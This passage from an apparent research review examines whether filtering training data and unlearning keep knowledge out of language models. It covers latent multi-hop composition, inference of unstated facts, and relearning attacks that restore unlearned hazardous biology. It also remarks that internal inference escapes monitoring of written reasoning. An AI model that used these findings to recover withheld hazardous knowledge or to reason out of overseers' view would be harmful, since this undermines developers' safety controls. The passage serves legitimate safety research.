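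Balesni and colleagues could not explain why a real fact made such a difference. One possibility is that the model learned to use Scala as both the answer to a question and the subject of one because it appears in both roles across many documents, whereas Hay appears in only a few facts. Experiments that control all of a model's training data are consistent with this explanation.

### Which facts a model has practised combining

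Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented 100,000 people, each with a biography, a closest friend and an enemy, and trained small models from scratch on text about them. The training text included everyone's biography, but only one of two groups also appeared in passages that combined facts about two people.

Without any combined text, the models correctly answered 97 percent of single-fact questions but only about 1 percent of two-step questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born. With the best mixture of combined text, accuracy on two-step questions rose to 76 percent for the exposed group but stayed at about 1 percent for the unexposed group. In that run, the models still answered 82 percent of single-fact questions about the unexposed group, so if they had retrieved one fact and then the other, they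 should have answered about two thirds of the two-step questions about that group. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed near 1 percent for both groups.

The 76 percent may overstate how well the models could compose facts. The text that helped gave, for example, the birthday of someone's closest friend without naming the friend. Text that named the friend had almost no effect by itself. The models may therefore have learned to connect a person directly to the friend's birthday. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that the models learned associations about particular people instead of a general way to combine facts. A filter for the withheld fact would remove the text that helped, because that text states the fact directly.

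Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model on artificial facts made of symbols. Every fact appeared by itself, and some also appeared in two-step examples that combined two facts. The model eventually learned to combine a fact it had only seen alone with one from the two-step examples, but only if the fact it had only seen alone came first. If it came second, accuracy stayed near chance however long the researchers trained the model.

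If language models work the same way, a model could work out where the novelist lives once its training has used Hale's home town as the second step of some other question. Text about where "the owner of the Crown Bakery" lives might be enough, even though it doesn't mention the novelist.

Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the upper layers. When the model answers a single question about where Hale lives, the lower layers find Whitby and the upper layers only have to turn it into output, so the upper layers aren't trained to look up Hale's home from an internal representation of Hale. When the researchers trained them to do this directly, without any new two-step examples, the model got much better at the combinations it had failed.

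### Changing the training text or the model

Venuto and Venuto achieved a similar result by changing only the training text. In their experiment, 5 percent of the facts never appeared in two-step examples. They presented every fact a second time with a blank placeholder in front, which moved the fact to the position it would have as the second step of a question. After long training, the model could combine even the facts it had never seen combined.

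This worked only if the training text still included the two-step examples and the facts from those examples also appeared in the new format. When only some of the other facts appeared in the new format, the model learned to combine only some of them. So a model can learn a general way to combine facts, but it needs evidence in the training text that the same method applies to all of them.

Another solution is to change the model to a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers more than once. A fact stored in the lower layers is then available again on the second pass, after the model has identified the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues found that looping let their model combine all the kinds of facts they tested.

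*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, in which the facts that never appeared in combination were about an entirely separate set of entities. After its first pass, the looped model gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 100 percent, but it correctly answered only 8.3 percent of the two-step questions about those entities.

The problem was that the model's internal representation of the bridge entity only loosely resembled the one it used when the entity's name appeared in text. When Fu and colleagues mixed the two representations in roughly equal parts before the second pass, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent without further training. This supports Balesni and colleagues' suggestion that a model can identify the right entity but represent it in a form it can't use for the next lookup.

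These experiments used small models and artificial facts. It isn't known how often ordinary text provides the right conditions. It may for well-known people and places, since writers often mention "the company's founder" or "the singer's home town" without giving a name. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether a model could also learn to combine facts that simply appear near each other in long documents.

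Ordinary pretraining seems to teach latent composition slowly. Allen-Zhu tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens of public text. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would score 33 percent, and only the largest transformers reached about 50 percent. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

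### Real facts and newer models

Larger models with much more training do far better at combining facts they learned in pretraining. A set of questions from January 2026 includes "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer immediately. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, got 9.7 percent of the two-step questions right and 3.9 percent of the three-step ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 31 and 7 percent, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 60 and 34 percent. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions.

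Shortcuts are unlikely to explain these scores. Few documents connect Tesla's age at death with a chemical element, and always giving the most common answer would score less than 5 percent. But the questions follow a few templates, and most use a number as the bridge entity. Numbers may be easier for models to use this way than the name of an obscure person. Scores also depend on the choice of facts. Opus 4 scored 52 percent on two-step questions about better-known facts.

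The highest scores also depended on adding meaningless text after the question. Counting from 1 to 300 in the prompt let the model do more internal computation before it had to answer. Without the counting, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 percent on two-step questions and 18 percent on three-step questions. Since users can't switch off Gemini's reasoning, the test started the model's reply for it and marked any answer that came back with reasoning as wrong. Gemini might still have done some reasoning that the test couldn't detect, which would make its scores too high. This seems fairly unlikely, because Gemini failed the four-step questions, which reasoning would have made much easier.

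The difference between these scores and the near-zero results on invented facts probably comes from both the models and the facts. The newer models are much more capable than those Balesni and colleagues tested, and their training data contains real facts in many more contexts. A developer can't assume that a current model will fail to combine two permitted facts just because a small model did.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extended Ryan Greenblatt's earlier work to 43 sets of tasks that models had to do without written reasoning. It measured how long people typically take to do tasks that a model gets right half the time. The researchers predicted from results up to April 2026 that this time could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

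GPT-6 Astra seems to have passed it in September 2026. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts that horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the tasks had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 sets. It made clear gains on tasks that require several steps in sequence, including one with a chain of lookups.

A smaller, informal test shows how Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* describes 24 prompts that Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each answered at least 20 times. One group of questions starts from a capital city, asks which inventor its airport is named after, and then asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The table shows how often the models were right for each way the question identified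 the city.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The post estimates Astra's limit at four or five steps when at least one of them needs a fairly rare fact, compared with two or three for Sol. Repeating one prompt 20 times shows how reliably a model answers that question, but gives little evidence of how well it answers others of the same length. Astra may also have skipped some of the steps.

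Astra's design might help explain the improvement. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes it as a looped transformer, although Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* treats this as a rumour. Looping would let Astra retrieve facts from the same layers more than once, as it did in the small models. But the informal test can't separate the effect of looping from the effects of other changes, and its author notes that OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence.

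### Composition in writing

For most uses of a model, how well it combines facts when it reasons in writing matters more than how well it does when it must answer immediately. The models that Balesni and colleagues tested could usually combine the invented facts when they wrote out the steps. On the January 2026 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 when it had to answer immediately, but it got 97 percent right when it could reason first.

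Training can also improve how well a model combines facts when it writes out its reasoning. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, trained models on Wikipedia articles and then asked questions that required facts from more than one article. The models first wrote out the articles they remembered, then answered. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72 percent of the questions correctly when it was trained on related articles in pairs, compared with 64 percent when it was trained on each article separately. Grouping more articles together eventually made the models' recall less accurate. The gain also depended on letting the model use one article as context while it learned the next. How a developer arranges permitted text can therefore affect what the model infers from it.

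Only a company that keeps the weights private can monitor a model's written reasoning or turn that reasoning off, and turning it off would make the model much less useful. Developers should therefore also test filtered models with written reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues judged their filtered models by the probabilities the models assigned to each answer, which measures only what a model can produce immediately. Their models were small and had little training in reasoning, so written reasoning might not have helped them much. A stronger model could fail the same test and still work out some answers, by reasoning in writing, from the biology that the filter left in.

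### What a filter has to remove

To stop a model from working out where the novelist lives, a filter would have to remove one of the two permitted facts, either everything that connects her with Hale or everything about where Hale lives. The better choice is whichever fact matters less for the rest of what the model should know. Losing either would do little harm in this example, but in biology the fact to remove might be a general principle that thousands of useful facts depend on.

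Removing one link is enough only if no other route leads to the withheld fact. Another document might say that the novelist swims at the same pool every morning, and a third that the pool is in Whitby. A filter has to break every route, although removing one fact can break several routes if they share it.

Suppose a model recalls each permitted fact 90 percent of the time and always combines facts correctly in writing. It will get the answer from a route that combines two facts 81 percent of the time. If the filter makes one of the two facts rarer, so that the model recalls it only 10 percent of the time, the success rate falls to 9 percent. But with three separate routes, each weakened in the same way, the model will find the answer about 25 percent of the time, assuming that it tries every route and that the routes fail independently.

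A developer could use a strong model to search the permitted text for facts that together imply a withheld one, but can't check every combination. A million facts make about half a trillion pairs, and some withheld facts follow only from three or more facts together. Filtering a whole subject, as O'Brien's team did, is more practical, since many of the facts that imply a withheld one will come from the same subject. But this also removes more knowledge that the developer wanted to keep, and it misses combinations of facts from other subjects.

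The experiments may exaggerate the danger in one respect, because their questions specify which route to take. For example, "Where does the novelist's housemate live?" points to Hale. To answer "Where does the novelist live?", a model would first have to identify her housemate as relevant. Someone who already knows that the housemate is relevant can ask the first question and needs the model only for the last step. Otherwise, the model has to search for a route by itself, which is much easier when it can write out its reasoning than in a single pass through its layers.

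## Can a model learn a fact that no document states?

In the earlier example, two documents together revealed where the novelist lives, and removing either one would have prevented the inference. Suppose instead that over the years she has told dozens of interviewers how far she travelled to each book festival. Someone who drew all the distances on a map could find her home. There is no obvious sentence for a filter to remove, because no single interview gives away the location, and removing any one of them would still leave enough information to work it out.

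Researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is out of context because the evidence is in the training documents, not the prompt, and inductive because the conclusion comes from combining many observations.

### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested a close version of this question in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337", then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on about 5,000 short statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or compass direction between the coded city and a known one.

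One distance places the coded city on a circle around the known city. A second distance usually narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third determines which is correct. The researchers added errors of up to 200 km to the distances. They also left out known cities within 2,000 km of the coded city, so that the model couldn't learn the answer from a close neighbour.

With none of the training statements in the prompt and no written reasoning, the models correctly named the city the code stood for 56 percent of the time, averaged over ten training runs. They also gave the right local dish a 57 percent probability when the four wrong options came from nearby countries, although the training statements never mentioned food. The fine-tuned models did much better than a model that tended to answer "Paris" regardless of the code would have done.

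The task was easier than it sounds because every prompt explained that the codes stood for real cities, and because those cities were famous. GPT-3.5 used the distances to narrow the answer down to a region, then favoured the best-known place in it. When the hidden city was Ankara, it named Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

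### Coins, functions and odd sums

The other four tasks had no connection with geography. The table describes all five and gives the results for GPT-3.5.

| Task | What the training examples showed | What the model had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from a coded city | The city's name | Right 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of four named coins | How biased each coin was | Usually right about the direction, poor on the exact bias |
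| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of 19 functions with random names | A definition of each function | Right for most of the simple ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two functions without names | Which two of five functions they were | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | The value of each hidden number | 80% probability on the right value, where guessing gives 50% |

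The coins show how many documents a model can draw on at once. An ideal observer needs at least 122 flips to tell with 90 percent confidence whether a coin lands heads 70 or 80 percent of the time. All the models were more likely to answer 80 percent than 70 percent, but this tendency was stronger in those trained on the 80 percent coin. The strength of this tendency was enough to identify the coin correctly for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

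The models' ability to infer functions was erratic. They could usually define functions such as x + 14, and in a separate run even x + 883, but they struggled with 3x + 2. They defined x − 1 correctly about 65 percent of the time and x + 5 almost never, and the researchers could only guess why. Applying two inferred functions one after the other was even harder. The models beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, although they had practised this with other functions.

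The researchers tested GPT-4 on four tasks, leaving out the Functions task to save money, and it did better than GPT-3.5 on all four. On three of them, GPT-4 was no better at the training task, so the improvement there must have come from what it could conclude from the examples. Scale is one possible reason, but the two models may also differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them.

GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, again without written reasoning. On the cities, coins and parity tasks, it did no better than the baseline. The fine-tuned models therefore probably inferred the hidden value during training, rather than recalling their training examples and solving the puzzle when asked. If so, a company that monitors a model's written reasoning would not see the inference.

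Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to infer unstated facts where it mattered for safety. Their fine-tuning data contained only hints, thousands for each city, while hints in ordinary pretraining data are scattered among billions of unrelated documents. But the models they tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date, and newer models are much better at combining facts internally, so the failures they found in 2024 are weak evidence of what current models can't infer.

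### Inferring a tendency, and recognising a description

Later work extended the idea from hidden facts about the world to facts about the model itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* describes a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to make choices that followed a pattern, such as always taking the riskier option.<br>

When asked about themselves, some of these models could report the pattern. The same 2025 paper gives "I am risky" as an example.

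Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, studied a related ability, inferring the most likely explanation for an observation (abduction). They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots: Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but contained no examples of them. The researchers then showed the models a conversation in one chatbot's style and asked for the chatbot's name.

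After one or more German replies, GPT-4o answered "Pangolin" at least 84 percent of the time. But it gave that name 49 percent of the time before seeing any replies, and it failed to identify the other two chatbots. GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. As with Istanbul, the model succeeded only when the correct answer was one it already tended to give.

This is a weaker inference than naming the hidden city, because the training documents did state what each chatbot does. It still matters for filtering, because a filter that removes examples of a behaviour but leaves descriptions of it may make the behaviour easier to train back in. When the researchers later trained GPT-4o on replies with more and more words that began with a vowel, the model already trained on the descriptions took four rounds to reach 50 percent such words, while one without that training took seven.

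### Chess without a single check

In the chess experiments described earlier, the moves that players made in check remained in the models' input even when the models weren't trained to predict them. Marosi and Antal also trained models only on the roughly 9 percent of games in which no check occurs. They tested these models on the first check in each of about 1,700 other games. The table compares models with 9.7 million to 163 million parameters.

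| Measure | Trained on games without a check | Fully taught |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked legal reply was the move played | 65–68% | 68–71% |
| Probability given to legal replies | 45–52% | 85–91% |
| Preferred the legal move on both boards of a pair | 65–78% | 93–97% |

The first row leaves out illegal moves, which in effect gives the models the rule they never learned. With that help they scored almost perfectly, whereas picking a legal reply at random would match the player's move 29 percent of the time, and picking the one most common in other games would match it 41 percent. The second row includes illegal moves, and there the models gave about half their probability to moves that the rules forbid.

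The third row tests whether the models had inferred anything about the rule itself. Suppose the king can step to either of two squares. On one board the first square is safe and the second is under attack, and on another the reverse is true. A model that ignored the position would prefer the same move on both boards and score zero. The models trained without checks usually preferred the safe move on both, and the largest did so most often.

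The models could have learned from ordinary play not to move the king onto an attacked square. Such a move is illegal whether or not the king is already in check, so players avoid it even in games without checks. But nothing in those games shows that a check overrides every other plan, which the models had not learned.

Examples taught the model what it was missing, but only for the kind of reply they showed. The researchers trained the smallest model on 3,072 replies to checks by a knight, which a player can't block because knights jump over other pieces. The probability it gave to legal replies to knight checks rose from 57 to 90 percent. Where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability fell from 39 to 35 percent, the same change as after training on ordinary moves. Training on forced blocks raised the probability to 89 percent in those positions but did not raise it for knight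 checks. The evidence is limited, with one small model and one run for each kind of reply, but the model seems to have learned separate responses instead of the general rule that it must get out of check.

Some conventions can't be inferred but are still very easy to learn. In a common notation for molecules, a digit marks where a ring of atoms opens, and the same digit marks where it closes. A model that was never trained to predict the closing digit assigned the correct one a probability of 0.04 percent. Two training steps after the researchers restored those targets, the probability was 36 percent. The model evidently already had most of what it needed to predict the digit. So even when a filter removes something that nothing else implies, a model may be able to learn it from a small leak.

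### Taking out the sentences behind a fact

The chess models learned a skill with clear rules, but facts about people and places are closer to what most filters target. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed the text that supports such facts. They trained one small model on English Wikipedia and another on a collection of freely licensed text. They tested each model on facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, using only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times in that model's training text. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it ranked the right answer first, out of about 32 options on average, for three different wordings.

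For each fact a model knew, the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both names in the fact, counting aliases and words such as "Polish" as mentions. If one of the names appeared fewer than 30,000 times in the training text, they also removed the sentences that mentioned only that name. Then they trained a new model on what was left.

Accuracy fell from 20.5 to 17.3 percent on Wikipedia and from 18.8 to 15.1 percent on the other collection. These are net changes, so they may understate how much removing the text mattered. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

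| | Wikipedia | Freely licensed text |
|---|---|---|
| Facts tested | 3,221 | 601 |
| Known before removal | about 660 | about 113 |
| Of these, lost after removal | 261 | 52 |
| Newly answered correctly | about 160 | about 30 |

The new models therefore lost 40 to 46 percent of the facts that the removal targeted, but they made up much of the loss by gaining correct answers to other questions. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing one fact can make a wrong answer about another less likely. With less text about Warsaw, for example, a model may become more likely to name Prague as the Czech capital. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so some answers may also have changed by chance.

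More than half of the targeted facts still survived. Guessing probably explains some of them. The study puts the success rate of random guessing at 0.1 percent or less, but a model that always gives the same answer would give it for all three wordings and be right about one time in 32. The researchers also targeted only facts that the first model had answered correctly, which favours facts that are easy to guess. Christoph and colleagues also studied models trained on Wikipedia, and their fitted curve gives 12 percent accuracy for facts with no matching sentences. Twelve percent of 3,221 is about 390, close to the roughly 400 Wikipedia facts that survived. The two studies scored answers differently, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that a model could keep this many facts without any sentence that states them.

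Learning from indirect evidence is harder to distinguish from guessing. Text that mentions Warsaw alongside the Vistula or Kraków hints at Warsaw's country without naming Poland. To see which sentences mattered, the researchers used influence functions, which estimate how a model's prediction would change if one training example were missing. For the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of the ten most influential sentences per question mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19 percent mentioned both. That suggests models rely heavily on text that doesn't state the fact. But sentences with one name are far more common, and the method tended to favour very short sentences, so the percentages are a rough guide.

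Imperfect removal must account for some of the rest. The search could miss unusual forms of a name, and it couldn't recognise a fact stated with a pronoun. Missed facts are most likely for famous places, because sentences that mention only one famous name stayed in the data. The researchers removed nearly every sentence that named an obscure person, so a model has little to use except the name itself. No published result shows how many of the surviving facts each of the three explanations accounts for.

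Grammar is a useful comparison because it consists of regularities. Words like "anymore" usually need a negative, so English speakers say "I'm not playing anymore" but not usually "I'm playing anymore". When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences containing such words from the training data, their largest model's accuracy fell from 86 to 54 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Yet Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, studied 15 grammatical patterns and found that most of the 60,000 most influential sentences for each pattern did not contain it. Removing influential sentences that lacked the pattern reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences at random. Indirect evidence can therefore help a model learn a regularity, but it can't always replace direct examples.

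### Arbitrary facts and inferable ones

These results make more sense if we ask how much the rest of the training text reveals about a fact. Let p be the probability that an ideal learner would give to the fact after reading everything except the statements of it. The information still missing, in bits, is

missing information = log₂(1/p)

A password of 12 random lower-case letters is an arbitrary fact with 26¹² possibilities, or about 56 bits, and no amount of other reading narrows them down. The identity of City 50337 is at the other extreme, because enough distances almost determine it. Most facts lie somewhere in between.

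A birth date shows how a fact can move along this scale. A date chosen at random from the 67,200 in the capacity experiments takes about 16 bits to specify. If another document mentions that the person turned 40 in 2020, only 366 dates remain, which takes about 8.5 bits. A report of a birthday party in early May would reduce that to perhaps three bits. A seemingly arbitrary date can therefore become easy to infer if the person is well known, because people write more about them.

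The earlier test with a scrambled list of capitals suggests that real facts get this kind of support, because late in training the model learned the real list from much less text than the scrambled one. Part of the difference may arise because the scrambled list contradicts what the model has already learned. An arbitrary fact such as a password contradicts nothing, so it might be easier to learn than the scrambled list, though still impossible to infer.

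### When removing the statements is enough

For passwords, access keys and other random strings, removing every copy is enough. The practical difficulty is finding the copies.

For private details such as a birth date or a home address, a filter should also remove clues that narrow them down. The safest approach is to remove the person from the training data altogether, which loses little useful data if the person is obscure. Two other 2026 studies cited by Sindlinger and colleagues support this. Models learned fewer facts about people and places when researchers removed or anonymised mentions of them. A model may still guess someone's nationality from their name, as a stranger could.

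Removing explicit statements is least reliable for facts that follow from a pattern with many examples, particularly when the answer is something the model already knows well. The city experiment met both conditions. Much of science does too, since a general principle and a set of measurements can imply a result that no paper in the training data reports. O'Brien's filtered models did no better than guessing on hazardous biology when each answer was scored separately, but the filter had removed whole documents about the subject, including many of the hints. The result supports broad filtering, at least for models of that size. It doesn't show that such facts are hard to infer, or that removing only the dangerous sentences would have worked.

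Before deciding how much text to remove, developers could test whether a model can learn a fact that no document states. They could train a model without the statements of a harmless fact from the same field, then compare the probability it gives the true answer with the probabilities it gives false answers that are equally plausible and well known. If the true answer consistently gets a higher probability, the remaining text contains hints, and the filter has to remove more than direct statements. Since GPT-4 inferred more than GPT-3.5 from the same examples, developers would need to repeat the test with each stronger model.

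## Why does removed knowledge come back so quickly?

Harmless Wikipedia text restored the knowledge of hazardous biology in O'Brien's circuit-broken models, so that knowledge must still have been in their parameters. Most unlearning methods continue training a finished model with an unusual objective, and the choice of objective helps explain why the knowledge returns.

### Three ways to train knowledge away

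Ideally, an unlearned model would behave exactly like one trained from scratch without the target text. Retraining is usually too expensive, so developers look for a shortcut.

The oldest shortcut is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to a piece of target text x. Ordinary training lowers the loss, −log p(x). Gradient ascent raises it, which is the same as minimising

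L = average of log p(x) over the target text

The gradient ascent objective has no lowest value, because a model can always make a text less probable. If training runs too long, the model writes nonsense on every subject. Gradient ascent also treats every word alike, so in a sentence about an author's birth year, it penalises "was born in" as heavily as the year. Developers therefore usually add a second term that rewards the model for still predicting the text it should retain, or for staying close to its old predictions on that text.

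Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows the process down. It adapts a method that trains a model to favour one reply over another, but it uses only the rejected replies, and the target text plays that part. If p₀(x) is the probability that the model gave to the text before unlearning, the objective is

L = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log[p(x) / p₀(x)])

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a setting. The push against a text, relative to gradient ascent, works out as 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where r is p(x) / p₀(x). At the start r is 1, so the two methods push equally hard. If β is 1 and the text has become ten times less probable, NPO pushes only 18 percent as hard as gradient ascent. The pressure fades as the model complies, so the model is less likely to collapse.

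Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), the method that Rathi and Radford compared with filtering, ignores the model's output and changes its internal activity. Let h(x) be the list of numbers by which a chosen layer represents the text, and h₀(x) the same list before unlearning. RMU minimises

L = ‖h(target) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retained) − h₀(retained)‖²

where u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push, and α sets how strongly to protect everything else. The first term replaces the layer's representation of any target text with the same meaningless list, which leaves the later layers little to work with. The second keeps the layer's activity on retained text as it was.

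*SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), classes gradient ascent and NPO as attempts to remove knowledge and RMU as an attempt to suppress it, but expresses doubt that the first two really remove it. It describes models trained by gradient ascent to unlearn facts about invented authors. The models usually made up an answer when asked a full question about an author, but could still give the right one when given only part of the same question.

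### Hidden or erased?

The return of a removed fact is evidence that the model still stored it, but only if the later training didn't teach it again. In many tests, researchers retrained a model on some of the removed material and measured how quickly its score recovered. A quick recovery could mean that the model had kept the facts, or just that they were easy to learn.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by retraining models on some of the removed facts and testing them on others. Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had the true year been 1949, the model would have learned that instead, and its parameters would be slightly different. After complete removal, nothing in the parameters should depend on which year was correct.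 In the notation of information theory,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ stands for the parameters before unlearning and U(θ) for those afterwards. I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected facts that a model could recall but that couldn't be inferred from one another, and unlearned all of them. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157. If unlearning had erased each fact, retraining on the 628 wouldn't help the model recall the 157. If unlearning had only given the model a general tendency not to produce such facts, retraining could reverse that tendency and bring back the 157 as well.

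Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three methods: gradient ascent with a term for retained knowledge, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The real facts came from three sources, namely the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU exam questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In the main comparison, unlearning could cost the model no more than 5 percent of its accuracy on retained knowledge. The result is a ratio:

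recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format can raise any model's score. For real facts, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method.

That figure slightly overstates the recovery because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60 percent on questions with four options, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score about 25 percent by guessing, a recovery rate of 42 percent. A recovery rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 53 percent, or roughly four fifths of the original lead over guessing. Even so, most of the knowledge was still there. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When the researchers applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep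 fell to 25 percent, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

This argument assumes that the 628 facts used for retraining don't give away the other 157. To check, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and gave the usual retraining to a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score was 31.2 percent, not far above guessing, which suggests that the retraining doesn't teach a model how to work out the answers. This control covers only the invented birthdays. For real events and exam questions, Deeb and Roger relied on careful selection to keep the facts independent.

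They also checked that the test can detect knowledge that is known to be there. They trained a model on the invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98 percent of them right. Then they made the model unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining quickly raised it to 83 percent, about the same as on the birthdays the model was meant to keep.

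The one exception was the model that had learned the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning. Its recovery rate after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers was below 35 percent, so its accuracy can't have been above 35 percent either, which is close to the score of the model that had never seen the birthdays. These methods may have erased most of what fine-tuning had added, although RMU did not. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They tried only one such set of facts, but the result is a warning about the many unlearning tests that teach a model invented facts and then remove them, because knowledge from pretraining may be much harder to remove.

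A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the knowledge is gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, because training a model on one part of a skill teaches it the rest.

### A thin change over intact storage

The simplest explanation is that unlearning changes how a model uses its knowledge without removing it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured changes in knowledge and changes in its use separately in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*.

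The researchers trained small models on an artificial language in which symbols expand into shorter symbols over several levels, much as a sentence divides into phrases and words. In the main experiment, each symbol had six interchangeable expansions. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six. At first, half of the expansions the models produced were missing from the new text, but that share soon fell almost to zero.

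But the models could still interpret the missing expansions. When these appeared earlier in a sequence, the models predicted a permitted ending almost as well as was theoretically possible. Internally, they still represented a missing expansion as equivalent to a permitted one. Both abilities eventually decayed, but only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to how the parameters move. With the training method they used, each step changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate, η. If every step is in the same direction, the parameter moves about ηt in t steps. If the directions are random, the steps partly cancel and it moves only about η√t. Moving 100η therefore takes about 100 steps in the first case and about 10,000 in the second.

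When the researchers tripled the learning rate, the models stopped producing the missing expansions in about a third of the time and lost their internal understanding of them in about a ninth of the time. This fits the account that fine-tuning pushed steadily against the behaviour while the underlying knowledge wore away through random drift. The internal understanding also decayed at the same rate as before when the researchers changed the objective to stop pushing once an expansion was improbable enough.

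A model trained on English and French gave similar results. After fine-tuning on English alone, it stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal handling of French began to break down only after about step 100. The model recovered French immediately if French returned to the training text before then, but much more slowly if it returned later. The pattern also appeared with English and Turkish. In programming models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, it appeared in only some tests.

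The main limitation is that these models lost a behaviour because training stopped including examples of it, without any direct training against it. Gradient ascent trains against the target much more forcefully and could damage stored knowledge sooner, but other work suggests that it often doesn't. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined features inside a model that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names. After unlearning by gradient ascent and related methods, the features for familiar names were weaker but those for unfamiliar names were no stronger, which suggests that the model still recognised the people it was supposed to have forgotten.

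*Erase or Hide?* (2025) adds that unlearning can repurpose some neurons to keep the target knowledge out of the model's output. The effect is easiest to see in models trained to forget on request. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024), such models carried the correct answer through every layer until the last, where they replaced it with a statement that they had forgotten. These models are a special case, because their training rewarded this behaviour.

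*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that suppression may require very little. In a very small network, a useful signal could survive just below the threshold for affecting the output, and restoring a single number from an earlier version of the network brought part of it back. The paper warns that this doesn't show that unlearning works the same way in large language models. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) also only conjectures that existing methods suppress answers and leave the knowledge intact.

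### Changes that are easy to reverse

Removed knowledge can return because it is still stored in the model, but that doesn't explain why so little training is enough to bring it back. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in the geometry of a model's internal activity.

We can think of the numbers that represent a token in a given layer as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, a few directions in this space, which Xiao and colleagues call the dominant components, accounted for most of the variation among the points for the target texts. The remaining directions, which they call the minor components, accounted for very little.

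Researchers measured how far unlearning moved the model's activity in each direction, and how much of that movement retraining undid. Gradient ascent and other methods mostly moved the activity along the dominant directions. Retraining often undid more than 90 percent of this movement, but much less of the movement along the minor directions.

A simplified mathematical model of training gives the same pattern. If σ² is the variance along a direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant, then

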